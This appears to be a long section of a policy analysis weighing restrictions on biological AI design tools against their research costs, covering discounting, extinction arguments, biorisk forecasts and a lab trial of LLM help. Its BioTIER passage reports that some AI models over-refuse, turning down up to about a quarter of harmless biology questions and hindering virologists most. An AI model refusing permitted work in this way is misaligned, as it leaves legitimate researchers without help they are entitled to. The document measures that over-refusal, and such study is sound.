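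Selgelid also reports an objection to a different rule that would allow such work only in laboratories with the highest level of containment. Poorer countries have few or no such laboratories, so the rule could exclude their scientists, even from research on diseases that threaten their own populations.

An executive order of May 2025 again restricted American funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. The order is too recent for a comparison like the one for stem cells, where the recovery became clear only from papers published three to six years after the policy. Counting halted projects would show which teams the order affected first, but the 2014 pause suggests that the count may be a poor predictor of how much work stops permanently.

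### What carries over to software

Much of the expense in the pathogen case came from buildings and equipment. Laboratories had to install barriers and alarms, which cost about as much to maintain as to buy. Biologists who use design tools do not need such protection. They can keep any model they have already downloaded, even if a later rule restricts it, and if they lose access to one tool they may find another. A restriction on software is therefore less likely to drive whole institutions out of a field, and any recovery should be faster than it was for stem cells.

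Vetting is harder to avoid under managed access, because somebody has to decide whether each applicant is a legitimate researcher. The decision is easy when the applicant is a professor with many publications, but harder when it is a student, a new company or a scientist in a country whose records are difficult to check. These applicants resemble the people who waited longest for clearance to work with pathogens.

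Berger and colleagues point out that the cost of reviewing research depends on how many proposals are read, including the many that turn out to be harmless. At the end of 2012, about 13,000 people had registered to work with select agents. A popular design tool can have many times that number of users, so checking all of them could make A, the cost of administration, large unless the restriction covered only the few most dangerous tools.

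*BioTIER*, a test from the research organisation SecureBio, directly measures how often chatbots block requests. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) used it to ask 52 AI models 542 questions written by biologists, ten times each. They judged that a model should answer 144 of these questions for anyone, and most of the models answered more than 98% of those 144.

The main exceptions were Anthropic's most heavily safeguarded models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3% of the harmless questions, refusing about 34 of the 144. Claude Opus 4.7 answered 78.7%, and other Claude models answered between 86.3% and 89.4%. The same models were also the best at refusing dangerous requests. Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the questions that Marshall and colleagues wanted models to refuse for the general public.

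These percentages probably overstate how often models refuse ordinary biologists. Marshall and colleagues deliberately included harmless questions on sensitive subjects such as virology and biosafety, and the strictest models' refusals were concentrated on those subjects. Safeguards that a plant scientist may never notice could affect a virologist every day.

The test also leaves out a possible loss to virologists. Another 149 questions concern research that could be misused but that legitimate scientists need to do. Marshall and colleagues recommend that verified researchers get answers to these questions, but they count a refusal as correct when the user is a member of the public. The test therefore counts a refusal as correct even when the user is a virologist who has no way to get verified.

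Stricter safeguards don't always block more harmless questions. Marshall and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in May and again in July 2026. Its refusal rate on questions that models should refuse rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, apparently because Google had tightened the safeguards, while its answers to harmless questions hardly changed. However, every model that refused more than 90% of the risky questions also refused at least 10% of the harmless ones, so the last improvements in safety may hinder researchers the most.

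A refusal may also delay an experiment by ten minutes rather than prevent it, since the biologist may be able to rephrase the question, ask another model or find the answer in a paper. Marshall and colleagues recorded the models' answers to single questions and did not follow anyone's research, so their figures cannot be converted into QALYs. They also tested chatbots, not design tools. Few design tools have documented safeguards, so a similar test of them would have little to measure.

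## How much weight later lives and later harms get

The rules on pathogens and stem cells slowed research almost at once, but the attack that a restriction on design tools might prevent could be decades away. An analyst weighing the two has to decide whether a death in 2050 counts as much as a death this year. Most cost-benefit analyses apply a discount rate, which gives the later death less weight, and there are several reasons for doing so.

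### Impatience, growth and doubt

Economists usually build the rate from a formula that goes back to the British mathematician Frank Ramsey in 1928:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate, and δ is pure time preference, or impatience, which gives a benefit less weight just because it comes later. g is the yearly growth in consumption per person, and η measures how fast extra money loses its value as people get richer. If η is 1, a pound is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. With growth of 2% a year, consumption doubles in about 35 years, so a pound received then counts as 50p today, even if δ is zero.

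Economic growth is a good reason to discount money but a poor one to discount lives. A year of good health doesn't lose half its value when the patient's income doubles. An analyst who values lives in money should also raise the value of a life-year as incomes grow, which cancels much of the discount. Tarsney (2017), in *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?*, examines both impatience and growth as grounds for discounting, and finds a discount rate unhelpful and misleading for climate policy. Growth may also stop, and a very severe pandemic would make it negative by leaving survivors poorer, so later losses would count for more.

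People discount their own futures heavily. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites a pooled analysis of experiments that found an average discount rate of about 33% a year, at which something ten years away keeps only 6% of its weight. People also tend to be less patient about health than about money. But these rates describe choices people make about their own lives, while a policy moves harm from some people to others. Many philosophers see no reason why a death should matter less because the victim was born later, and Ramsey called that kind of discounting "ethically indefensible".

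In *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*, Nesje, Drupp and colleagues surveyed 29 philosophers and 197 economists who had published on the subject. Both groups most often chose zero for δ, the rate of pure time preference, but 64% of the philosophers who answered did so, compared with 25% of the economists. Only 15 philosophers gave any numbers, so the 64% figure is uncertain. The two groups gave the same average for the overall discount rate r, 2.27%.

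One argument for a positive δ, from a philosopher in the survey, is that it is acceptable, and often required, to give more weight to people who are nearer and dearer to us. Another is that a zero rate can demand enormous sacrifices from people alive now for the far larger number who may come later. But any constant positive rate eventually reduces the weight of distant generations to almost nothing.

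Another reason to discount later benefits is that they may never arrive, which doesn't imply that later lives matter less. The Stern Review, a British government study of the economics of climate change, used a δ of 0.1% to allow for human extinction, according to *Exploring cost-benefit analysis of research, development and innovation infrastructures* (2016), and critics called the resulting discount rate too low. One economist told Nesje and colleagues that catastrophic risk justified "0.2% or so". Taken literally, even a 0.1% annual risk of extinction adds up to nearly 10% over a century. More ordinary doubts justify a higher rate, because a better drug or a new defence may make today's forecast irrelevant. The economist Matt Clancy discounts for doubtful forecasts in a model of science and biological risk.

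An analyst of design tools should keep this last reason out of the general rate as far as possible. *Social Discounting and the Long Rate of Interest* (2013) argues that the risk of calamity belongs in the description of a project's returns, separate from time preference. The inequality already includes that risk as the probability p. An analyst who also raises r because a biological catastrophe is likely counts the danger twice, the second time in the wrong direction, since a higher r gives a future catastrophe less weight.

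### What the rate does to each side

The delay formula, B × T, counts every lost year in full. With a discount rate, a benefit t years away has a weight of e^(−rt), and adding up the T lost years gives

loss = (B/r)(1 − e^(−rT))

When r × T is small, this is very close to B × T. The illustrative calculations in the table cover a treatment that saves 1,000 lives a year and also show how much weight a single later event keeps.

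| Yearly rate | Loss from a 2-year delay (lives) | Loss from going without for 30 years (lives) | Weight of a catastrophe 24 years away | Weight of a catastrophe 100 years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1,996 | 29,100 | 95% | 82% |
| 2% | 1,961 | 22,600 | 62% | 14% |
| 3% | 1,941 | 19,800 | 49% | 5% |
| 5% | 1,903 | 15,500 | 30% | 0.7% |

The discount rate hardly changes the weight of a short delay. Raising it from 0.2% to 3% cuts the permanent loss by about a third and halves the weight of a catastrophe in 2050.

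The discount rate can change whether a restriction is worthwhile. The invented restriction that protects 30,000 QALYs a year and gives up 10,000 looked clearly worthwhile. Suppose it guards against an attack 24 years from now that uses a tool released today and still in circulation. At a 3% discount rate, the protection shrinks to about 14,600 QALYs, and to 9,600 once the analyst also discounts the 30 years that each victim would have lived. The restriction gives up about 9,900 QALYs after discounting, so it is no longer worthwhile. At 0.2%, it still protects nearly three times as many QALYs as it gives up.

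But the benefits of a design tool are also some way off. If the delayed drugs would not have reached patients for another ten years, the loss from delaying them, discounted at 3%, falls to about 7,300 QALYs, and the restriction again does more good than harm. The result depends on which side lies further in the future, and by how much. Discounting only the catastrophe, while treating the medical benefits as immediate, biases the comparison towards openness.

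When experts disagree about the discount rate, averaging the weights they would give to future harms produces a rate that falls over time. Suppose half of a group want 1% and the other half 5%. Over ten years the average matches a single rate of 2.8%, but over a century it matches 1.7%, because the experts who want 5% give almost no weight to harms that far away and nearly all the remaining weight comes from those who want 1%. *The Weitzman Premium on the Social Cost of Carbon* (2025) describes how the economist Martin Weitzman worked out such a falling rate from the preferences of 2,160 economists. Britain and France lower their official rates after 30 years. A falling rate would add little weight to a catastrophe in 2050 but a great deal to one in 2150.

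### When extinction outweighs delay

The table covers events that kill people but do not end humanity. If a catastrophe could end humanity, the analyst also has to decide how much weight to give the people who would never be born.

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) argues that safety matters far more than speed in settling space. If each star could support ten billion people, the galaxies nearest to ours could hold about 10²³, and every second of delay in settling them forgoes over ten trillion possible lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years loses 1% or less of the whole future. A one-percentage-point chance of extinction also reduces the expected value of that future by 1%. Cutting the risk by one point is therefore worth a delay of over ten million years.

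By the same ratio, a restriction that set all technology back by a year would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of extinction by more than one in a billion. No plausible estimate of D could outweigh that. The argument holds even if a catastrophe is unlikely, but only if nobody would survive it or humanity would never recover. A pandemic that killed ten million people would be a disaster, but the argument wouldn't apply to it because the survivors would have descendants.

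Discounting is the most direct objection to Bostrom's argument. If the future brings the same benefit every year and the discount rate is constant, reducing extinction risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of five years at a rate of 0.2% and four months at 3%. Bostrom writes that his conclusion would survive some discounting. That can hold if the rate falls towards zero, but a constant rate defeats the argument, even if it is far below market interest rates.

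Even someone who rejects impatience has to allow for later extinction risks. In Growiec and Prettner's model, children can make up for an individual's death, but nothing can make up for extinction. So when each generation exactly replaces itself, a family's discount rate equals the yearly chance of extinction. If that chance stayed at 0.1% forever, humanity could expect to last about 1,000 more years, and the worthwhile delay would fall from ten million years to ten. The 2003 argument therefore works only if the risk falls almost to zero after some dangerous period.

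Growiec and Prettner go further and conclude that a greater threat of extinction reduces the incentive to prevent it, and they name pandemic prevention among the areas where this could explain underinvestment. Their conclusion follows for a measure that removes a fixed amount of risk, because a greater threat shortens the future it protects. But if a measure removes a fixed share of a constant yearly risk, doubling that risk doubles the amount removed and halves the expected future, so the measure's value stays the same. The term e in the inequality is a share, so the paradox is weaker for restrictions than Growiec and Prettner's conclusion implies.

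Others distrust calculations that multiply a tiny probability by an enormous future. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom valued cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point at more than 100 million lives. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom recalls feeling "extremely uneasy" that politicians might take the claim literally as a guide to policy. Nobody can measure a change that small, so an advocate could defend almost any restriction by claiming that it reduces risk by that much. An opponent could just as easily claim that faster vaccine research lowers the risk of extinction by the same amount, and multiplying both claims by the same enormous future would not show which policy is better.

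### Counting only people now alive

Bostrom's 2003 paper also considers the person-affecting view that only people who exist, or will exist anyway, matter. On this view, extinction is bad because it kills people, and the absence of later generations is not a further loss. He estimated that extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the roughly six billion people then alive, a loss in the same range as those from world poverty and disease. Speed then competes seriously with safety, since people who die while waiting for a cure can't benefit from it later.

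Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works this out in detail. The paper concerns AI in general, and specifically superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It is not about biological design tools. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average and that a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. An immediate launch with a probability x of killing everyone raises life expectancy if

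(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below 97%.

He then lets people wait while researchers make the system safer. Let m₀ be the yearly chance of death now (1 in 40), m₁ the chance after a successful launch (1 in 1,400), and s the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. His result amounts to launching as soon as the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + s + r)

Each extra year of waiting makes the launch safer, but more people die of ordinary causes in the meantime. The formula gives the wait at which these two effects balance. For example, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait without discounting is about nine years, and the launch then carries a 19% chance of killing everyone. With a 3% discount rate, the best wait is about eleven years and the remaining risk is 15%.

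Discounting weakened the case for the invented restriction, but it makes this decision more cautious because the benefit in Bostrom's calculation, centuries of extra life, is distant and the danger is close. He finds that the effect can reverse if life after the launch would be much better as well as longer, because impatient people would then want the improvement sooner.

The extreme results come from the size of the assumed gain in life expectancy. If life expectancy rose only from 40 years to 60, the tolerable risk in the simple model would fall from 97% to 33%. No one expects a single protein-design tool to add even those 20 years. If a tool gave everyone alive one extra month, the tolerable risk of killing everyone would be at most 0.2%. A restriction that prevented a larger risk would be worthwhile even for someone who gave no weight to future generations.

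Haggstrom objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, whom existing people care about. He argues that most people would not accept a high chance of everyone dying in return for a very long life, even if the calculation favored it. Bostrom does allow for concern for others, but only for other living people, and he thinks that the love of the old for the young and of the young for the old roughly cancels out. Haggstrom also wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anybody takes such a risk. Consent is a problem on both sides of the dispute over biological tools, because the people endangered by an open release have not agreed to it, and patients who wait longer for treatments because of a restriction have not agreed to that either.

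Bostrom's model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also treats a 19% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 19% of people. The expected number of deaths is the same, but in the second case humanity survives. Bostrom accepts that the calculations are incomplete. He leaves the interests of possible future people for later work, says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and lists ways a pause could backfire. In a preface, he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers.

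### Which disputes about biological tools are about discounting

Most of the disagreement about the losses restrictions cause has nothing to do with the discount rate. Raising the rate from 0.2% to 5% changes the loss from a two-year delay by about 5%, whereas estimates for a month of COVID-19 vaccination differ about thirtyfold. Disputes over how much risk a restriction removes are also factual. People who disagree about whether a restricted user will find another tool would still disagree if they all used a discount rate of zero.

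Discounting matters more when a restriction permanently ends a line of research or guards against an attack several decades away. Even then, using a discount rate of 0.2% instead of 3% changes the weight of a catastrophe in 2050 by a factor of two, which is small compared with a tenfold disagreement about p. An analyst can run the comparison at both rates and will often get the same answer.

Whether to count future people is a separate question from whether to discount later lives, though the two are often confused. Someone can apply no discount and still count only people now alive, as Bostrom's simplest model does. For a pandemic that kills ten million people in 2050, this restriction makes a modest difference to both harms and benefits, because it leaves out the youngest victims and also the children not yet born whom an earlier vaccine would have saved. It becomes decisive only if a biological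 attack could end humanity. Two people who agree on every medical benefit and every probability could then reach opposite conclusions about the same tool, and more evidence about biology would not resolve their disagreement.

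## How likely and how large a biological catastrophe might be

The available estimates of p, the yearly probability of a catastrophe, come from several panels of forecasters, each of which answered a slightly different question. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, reports no suspected case of a biological weapon killing 100,000 people, so the panels had no attack of that size to base their estimates on. There is more historical evidence for H, the harm, because natural pandemics have killed millions, but the worst cases that forecasters worry about have never happened.

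### The 2022 tournament

The most quoted figures come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included 89 superforecasters, meaning generalists with a measured record of accurate forecasts, and 80 experts, 14 of them in biological risk. According to *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024), participants first forecast alone, then discussed their answers with fellow superforecasters or fellow experts, and then joined mixed groups in which superforecasters and experts tried to persuade each other. They could revise their forecasts at each stage.

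The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions that would be settled by 2024 or 2030. Such prizes are impractical for questions about 2100, so on some questions the organisers also rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say. This encourages careful thought but also rewards knowing the prevailing opinion.

The main biology question was whether a genetically engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity, about 80 million people, within a five-year period. The median superforecaster put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 4%, and the median biorisk expert put it at 10.25%. Clancy also gives the medians for earlier dates. The yearly rates in the table are illustrative and are calculated from these medians. Each rate covers the years since the previous date.

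| By the end of | Superforecasters | Implied yearly rate | Experts | Implied yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.25% | 0.03% | 1.22% | 0.15% |
| 2050 | 1.5% | 0.06% | 8% | 0.36% |
| 2100 | 4% | 0.05% | 10.25% | 0.05% |

The two groups' forecasts imply the same yearly risk after 2050. They disagree only about the years before then, especially the 2030s and 2040s, when the yearly risk implied by the experts' forecasts is about six times the other group's. These estimates are rough because the median answer to each question may come from a different person.

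The experts' forecasts also seem inconsistent. The median expert forecast zero uses of a biological weapon that killed at least 100,000 people before 2050, which is hard to reconcile with an 8% chance that an engineered pathogen kills 80 million people by then. Williams suggests that the experts may not have connected their answers, or may have been thinking of a route the questions didn't cover, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen. A laboratory accident is another possible route. Eight of the 14 experts were graduate students, and the organisers recruited partly among people who study existential risk, so the group does not represent biosecurity experts as a whole. The superforecasters have a better record, but it comes from questions about the near future.

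The participants' reasons are more informative than their median estimates. Many doubted that anyone would want a biological weapon, since an attacker cannot aim it and other weapons are cheaper and more reliable. Others replied that indiscriminate killing might appeal to a terrorist group that wanted to kill everyone, or to a state without nuclear weapons that wanted a deterrent. They also disagreed about how hard it would be to make a pathogen both deadly and contagious enough.

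For natural pathogens, teams could start from the historical record. They most often put the historical rate of a pathogen killing over 1% of humanity at 0.3% to 0.35% a year, which would mean a chance of more than 20% by 2100. The superforecasters' median forecast was only 3.6%, mostly because they expected modern medicine to contain outbreaks that would have killed far more people in earlier centuries.

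### Forecasts with and without AI

The tournament ended a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a 2025 study from the Forecasting Research Institute, Williams and colleagues asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters how AI would change the risk of a "human-caused epidemic (causing >100,000 deaths) in 2028". That death threshold is about 800 times lower than the tournament's, so the two sets of figures cannot be compared directly.

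The median expert put the risk at 0.3% for the year. That estimate rose to 1.5% if an LLM had matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures skill at troubleshooting experiments, and to 1.25% if AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The 1.25% estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against users who try to get round the safeguards and the law required DNA companies to screen customers and orders. On these figures, the two measures together would remove nearly 90% of the risk that AI had added.

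Most participants expected LLMs to reach the virologists' level only after 2030, but when the institute ran the test with SecureBio, OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers implied that the risk for 2028 was five times their stated estimate.

There are two reasons to be careful with that reading. First, a forecast of the form "if this happens, the risk is 1.5%" also reflects whatever else the forecaster would infer from the event, such as faster AI progress in general, so the difference is not purely the effect of one capability. Second, the test is written, so a high score shows only that a model can give good advice about an experiment. In 2025 it was unclear whether a beginner could use that advice, and the question has since been partly answered.

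### What novices managed in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomised trial of whether LLMs help novices do laboratory biology. The trial gave 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience, eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training and a list of goals, but no scientific instruction. Three core tasks represented the main steps in making a virus, and the final product was a harmless virus. Everyone could use the internet, but only a randomly chosen half could use LLMs, which were the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off.

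Four of the 77 participants with LLMs completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial expecting about 19% to succeed without LLMs and 40% with them. Because so few succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other measures tended to favor the LLM group. Of that group, 68.8% succeeded in growing human cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the LLM group succeeded about six days earlier. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues used a statistical model to pool all the tasks and estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. The trial is therefore compatible with no benefit, or even a small handicap, but it makes a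 fivefold benefit very unlikely for these people and models.

The models are now old. Most predate the trial, which ended in August 2025, and the two newest became available during its last weeks. Participants also had only four hours of training in using them. On the other hand, the work was easier than it would be for an attacker, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and set separate tasks that nobody had to combine into a complete project. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst that the best models could do.

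The Forecasting Research Institute used the trial to test its forecasters. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results came out. The median forecast was that 27% of the LLM group would finish, about five times the actual figure. The virologists, who knew most about the work, were the least accurate, with a forecast of 40%, while the superforecasters expected 16%.

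After learning the results, the respondents cut their median estimate of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. This forecast covered accidental or deliberate outbreaks that caused at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 who answered the second survey, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. They would raise their estimate to 0.7% if a repeat with newer models found 25% succeeding with LLMs and 5% without, but they expected only 7% to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030.

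These answers suggest that forecasters give written tests less weight than the 2025 experts did. LLMs had already matched the virologists when the second panel started, yet its first estimate was 0.3%, not 1.5%. However, the two panels had different members, and the median does not show how much respondents disagreed. In the first survey, a quarter of respondents put the risk below 0.005% and another quarter put it above 1%, at least a 200-fold difference.

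### Is practical skill still the barrier?

In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, SecureBio researcher Jasper Götting describes a "pretty stark qualitative difference" between receiving a complete answer from a chatbot and searching for the pieces, probably without success. He was replying to sceptics, who used to argue that chatbots could tell an attacker only what a search engine would find. His point is that chatbots reduce the effort needed, and many failed plans may have ended for lack of effort.

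A stronger version of the sceptical case starts from tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire by doing a task and watching others do it, and that nobody has fully written down. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies past weapons programmes, is its best-known advocate. Pandora Report's *Biodefense Goes Local, H5N1 Hits Mink Farms, and AI Reshapes Bioweapons Risk* (2026) summarises her argument that threat assessments overstate how much AI lowers the barriers to developing bioweapons. She argues that they neglect tacit knowledge, the difficulty of integrating the stages of development, and the need for an organisation that can sustain a complex project.

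Clancy cites her 2014 book to argue nearly the opposite. If the main obstacle has been a lack of research skill, and getting materials has been a smaller one, then a technology that supplies skill is the kind that would matter. Both sides accept her history but disagree about whether AI can substitute for a colleague in the same lab.

The trial supports each side in part. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM, which fits the idea that people learn laboratory work by watching it. Those who used LLMs most did no better at growing cells than those who used them least. But experts had expected growing cells to depend more on tacit knowledge than any other task, and over half of the internet group managed it without a teacher. In the DNA assembly task, much of the trouble was that the models often gave wrong answers. Better models may well correct this lack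 of good information, so it should not count as evidence that hands-on skill will always protect us.

Company test results have moved away from the sceptics' view. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of published research, found the existing studies immature, often speculative and limited in method. According to *How to solve AI biosecurity*, the review concluded that current LLMs and biological tools posed no immediate risk. Within months OpenAI had reversed its reassuring assessment, and in May 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 had improved people's performance 2.53-fold in a trial on acquiring biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues add that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. That is a reasonable ground for caution, but weak evidence that the models would provide such help.

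### Harm, and why the average depends on the worst cases

COVID-19 is the natural yardstick for H. The World Health Organization estimated 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, compared with the 5.4 million COVID-19 deaths that governments reported. The International Monetary Fund expected the economic cost to pass $12.5 trillion, according to a January 2022 Reuters report cited in FP Analytics' *Battling Biothreats* (2024). That figure measures lost output and excludes the value of lives lost.

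Natural pandemics of this size are fairly likely. The forecasting company Airfinity put the chance of a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 by 2033 at 27.5% (Fortune, 2023). That is about 3% a year, or nearly 500,000 expected deaths a year if each such pandemic kills 15 million people. Before COVID-19, Fan, Jamison and Summers (2018) estimated in *Pandemic risk: how large are the expected losses?* that pandemic influenza alone causes about 720,000 expected deaths a year. They put the expected annual loss, including the value of those lives, at $500 billion, or 0.6% of world income.

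A human-caused epidemic of the same size, at a yearly chance of 0.3%, would add 45,000 expected deaths a year. By this estimate, natural pandemics are a much larger problem, and the case for restricting any tool looks modest. The case becomes strong only if engineered epidemics could be far worse than COVID-19, and its strength then depends on how quickly the probability of an epidemic falls as its size rises.

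Suppose that an epidemic that kills 100,000 people has a 0.3% chance of happening each year, and that epidemics can also come in four larger sizes, each ten times the last, up to a billion deaths. The table gives illustrative results for three assumptions about how quickly epidemics become rarer as they get larger.

| Each tenfold larger epidemic is rarer by a factor of | Expected deaths a year | Share from the billion-death case |
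|---|---|---|
| 30 | 450 | 1% |
| 10 | 1,500 | 20% |
| 3 | 53,000 | 70% |

If epidemics ten times as large are more than ten times as rare, small epidemics account for most of the average harm, and an analyst can ignore the extremes. If they are less than ten times as rare, each larger size adds more to the average than the one before, and the result depends mostly on the largest case included. This is called a fat-tailed distribution. Three analysts who agree on the 0.3% can therefore disagree a hundredfold about the expected harm if they include different largest cases.

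The tournament participants' forecasts fall in the fat-tailed range. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters gave a 4% chance of an engineered pathogen killing at least 1% of humanity and a 0.8% chance of one killing at least 10%, which is only five times lower. The biorisk experts gave 10.25% and 3%, a drop of about three times. For human extinction, which the survey defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors, the superforecasters gave 0.01% and the experts gave 1%.

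In another illustrative calculation, counting each event at its minimum size gives at least 120,000 expected deaths a year from the superforecasters' forecasts and 1.3 million from the experts'. Extinction accounts for less than a tenth of the superforecasters' figure and nearly four-fifths of the experts', and only seven biorisk experts completed that last survey. Clancy uses a fuller method to put the forecasts into a cost-benefit model and finds a 20-fold gap between the two groups in yearly mortality risk and a 140-fold gap in extinction risk.

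The economist Martin Weitzman gave the general argument in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). An analyst has only a limited number of observations from which to estimate the spread of possible outcomes. The true spread might be much larger than the data suggest, and allowing for this turns a thin-tailed bell curve into a fat-tailed distribution. Weitzman combined this with the usual assumption that an extra pound is worth C^(−η) to someone who consumes C, where η is the same quantity as in Ramsey's discounting formula. That value rises without limit as C falls towards zero. In Weitzman's model, the probability of near-zero consumption shrinks too slowly to offset the rise, so the expected loss is infinite. He called this the "dismal theorem".

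Taken literally, the theorem implies that society should spend almost everything it has to reduce the danger. Weitzman did not recommend that. He limited the loss, based on what people will pay to avoid death, and pointed out that the answer then depends heavily on the limit chosen.

William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under narrow conditions. The probability distribution must have a sufficiently fat tail, and the loss must grow without bound as consumption approaches zero. If the loss from the worst outcome is finite, the expected loss is finite too. The theorem's reasoning would also justify unlimited spending against any catastrophe with a tiny probability, such as an asteroid strike, and no society spends that way.

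Nordhaus's objection has particular force for pandemics, because the population limits how many people an epidemic can kill. If an analyst counts only people now alive, the limit is about eight billion deaths, and the average is always finite. Counting future generations raises the limit enormously, as in Bostrom's argument about delay. A weaker form of Weitzman's problem remains, because the average, though finite, depends mainly on epidemics of sizes that have never been observed.

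### The part that a design tool adds

A restriction can remove at most the risk that the restricted tool adds, so e and p have to cover the same catastrophes. Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly chance of any severe pandemic is 3%, the yearly chance of a human-caused one is 0.3%, and restricting a tool would remove a tenth of the human-caused risk. The restriction then cuts the yearly risk by 0.03 percentage points. An analyst who takes the 3% from one source and the tenth from another and multiplies them gets 0.3 points, which is ten times too high.

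None of the panels asked about design tools separately. The 2025 and 2026 surveys concerned LLMs, and their figures for human-caused outbreaks include laboratory accidents, whose frequency is disputed. The closest to a separate estimate is in Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), which covers epidemics started by lone attackers or very small groups and excludes states and large organisations.

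Without further help from AI, Righetti puts the yearly chance of such an epidemic at 0.15% and the expected deaths at about 2,000 a year. If AI could teach laboratory skills and help plan an attack, and nobody took countermeasures, the chance would rise to 1.0% and the expected deaths to 14,000. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work estimated a smaller rise, from 0.1% to 0.6% and from 2,000 deaths to 8,000. His scenario assumes that AI has enabled another 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. The 2025 trial found no such increase, though its tasks and participants were different.

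Righetti then adds tools that help to discover new viruses, and the expected deaths rise by 36,000, to 50,000 a year. That increase is the closest available figure for what design tools might contribute, but it applies only if AI already teaches the laboratory skills. Without those skills, most people could do little with a better design. The estimate is also extremely uncertain, ranging from 3,000 to 984,000.

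The fat tail matters here too, because Righetti's headline figures are the medians of his simulations, and expected value requires the mean. His range around the 14,000 figure is 1,200 to 305,000. If the uncertainty is roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the mean is about four times the median, or nearly 60,000. That conversion is illustrative, but using 14,000 in the inequality probably understates the danger Righetti describes.

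Design tools may also affect the size of an epidemic more than its probability. Halstead had this worry about experts who push the scientific frontier. If a tool left p, the yearly chance of an attack, at 0.1% but raised the expected deaths from 2 million to 6 million, it would add 4,000 expected deaths a year. In that case e has to mean the share of the expected harm that a restriction removes.

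There is little evidence on how much AI tools help skilled users. In a test that Anthropic published in 2026, biologists with doctorates wrote better plans for a catastrophic biological scenario when they could use its models, scoring 0.64 against 0.37 for those with only the internet. The assessors judged none of the plans fully workable. The test covered only written plans, and it used LLMs rather than biological design tools. No published trial seems to have given trained biologists a design tool and measured how much further they got in the laboratory, although they would benefit most from one.

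## What happens when users can switch to another tool

Restricting a tool can remove the risk it adds only if the attackers who lose access don't find a replacement. Researchers who lose access look for replacements too. Substitution, meaning the use of another tool, dataset or supplier, reduces both the risk a restriction prevents and the research benefits lost, so anyone who counts it in one estimate has to count it in the other.

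### How switching changes the sum

Suppose, as an invented example, that a restriction would reduce benefits by 100,000 QALYs a year and prevent an expected loss of 150,000 if nobody had an alternative tool. Suppose also that anyone who switches gets a tool that is just as good. The table gives four cases, in thousands of QALYs a year.

| Researchers who can switch | Attackers who can switch | Benefit lost | Harm prevented | Net result |
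|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100 | 150 | +50 |
| 80% | 80% | 20 | 30 | +10 |
| 80% | 95% | 20 | 7.5 | −12.5 |
| 95% | 80% | 5 | 30 | +25 |

When both groups switch at the same rate, the harm prevented is one and a half times the benefit lost, whatever the rate. Good alternatives therefore greatly reduce the net benefit of a worthwhile restriction, but don't make it harmful.

Administrative costs can make a restriction do more harm than good when users can switch to another tool, because these costs don't fall in proportion to the restriction's other effects. Suppose that checking users and running filters costs the equivalent of 15,000 QALYs a year. If users have no alternative, the restriction prevents the loss of 150,000 QALYs a year and causes the loss of 115,000, including administration. If 80% of both researchers and malicious users can switch, it prevents the loss of 30,000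 and causes the loss of 35,000. Administrative costs would fall somewhat, since fewer researchers would apply for access if they could use another tool, but a vetting system needs staff and software even if few people use it.

If 80% of researchers can switch to another tool, the restriction breaks even when about 87% of attackers can switch too. It does more good than harm if the share of attackers is lower than that, and more harm than good if it is higher. No published study seems to have measured either rate, let alone to within a few percentage points, and "most people could find something else" is consistent with both 80% and 95%.

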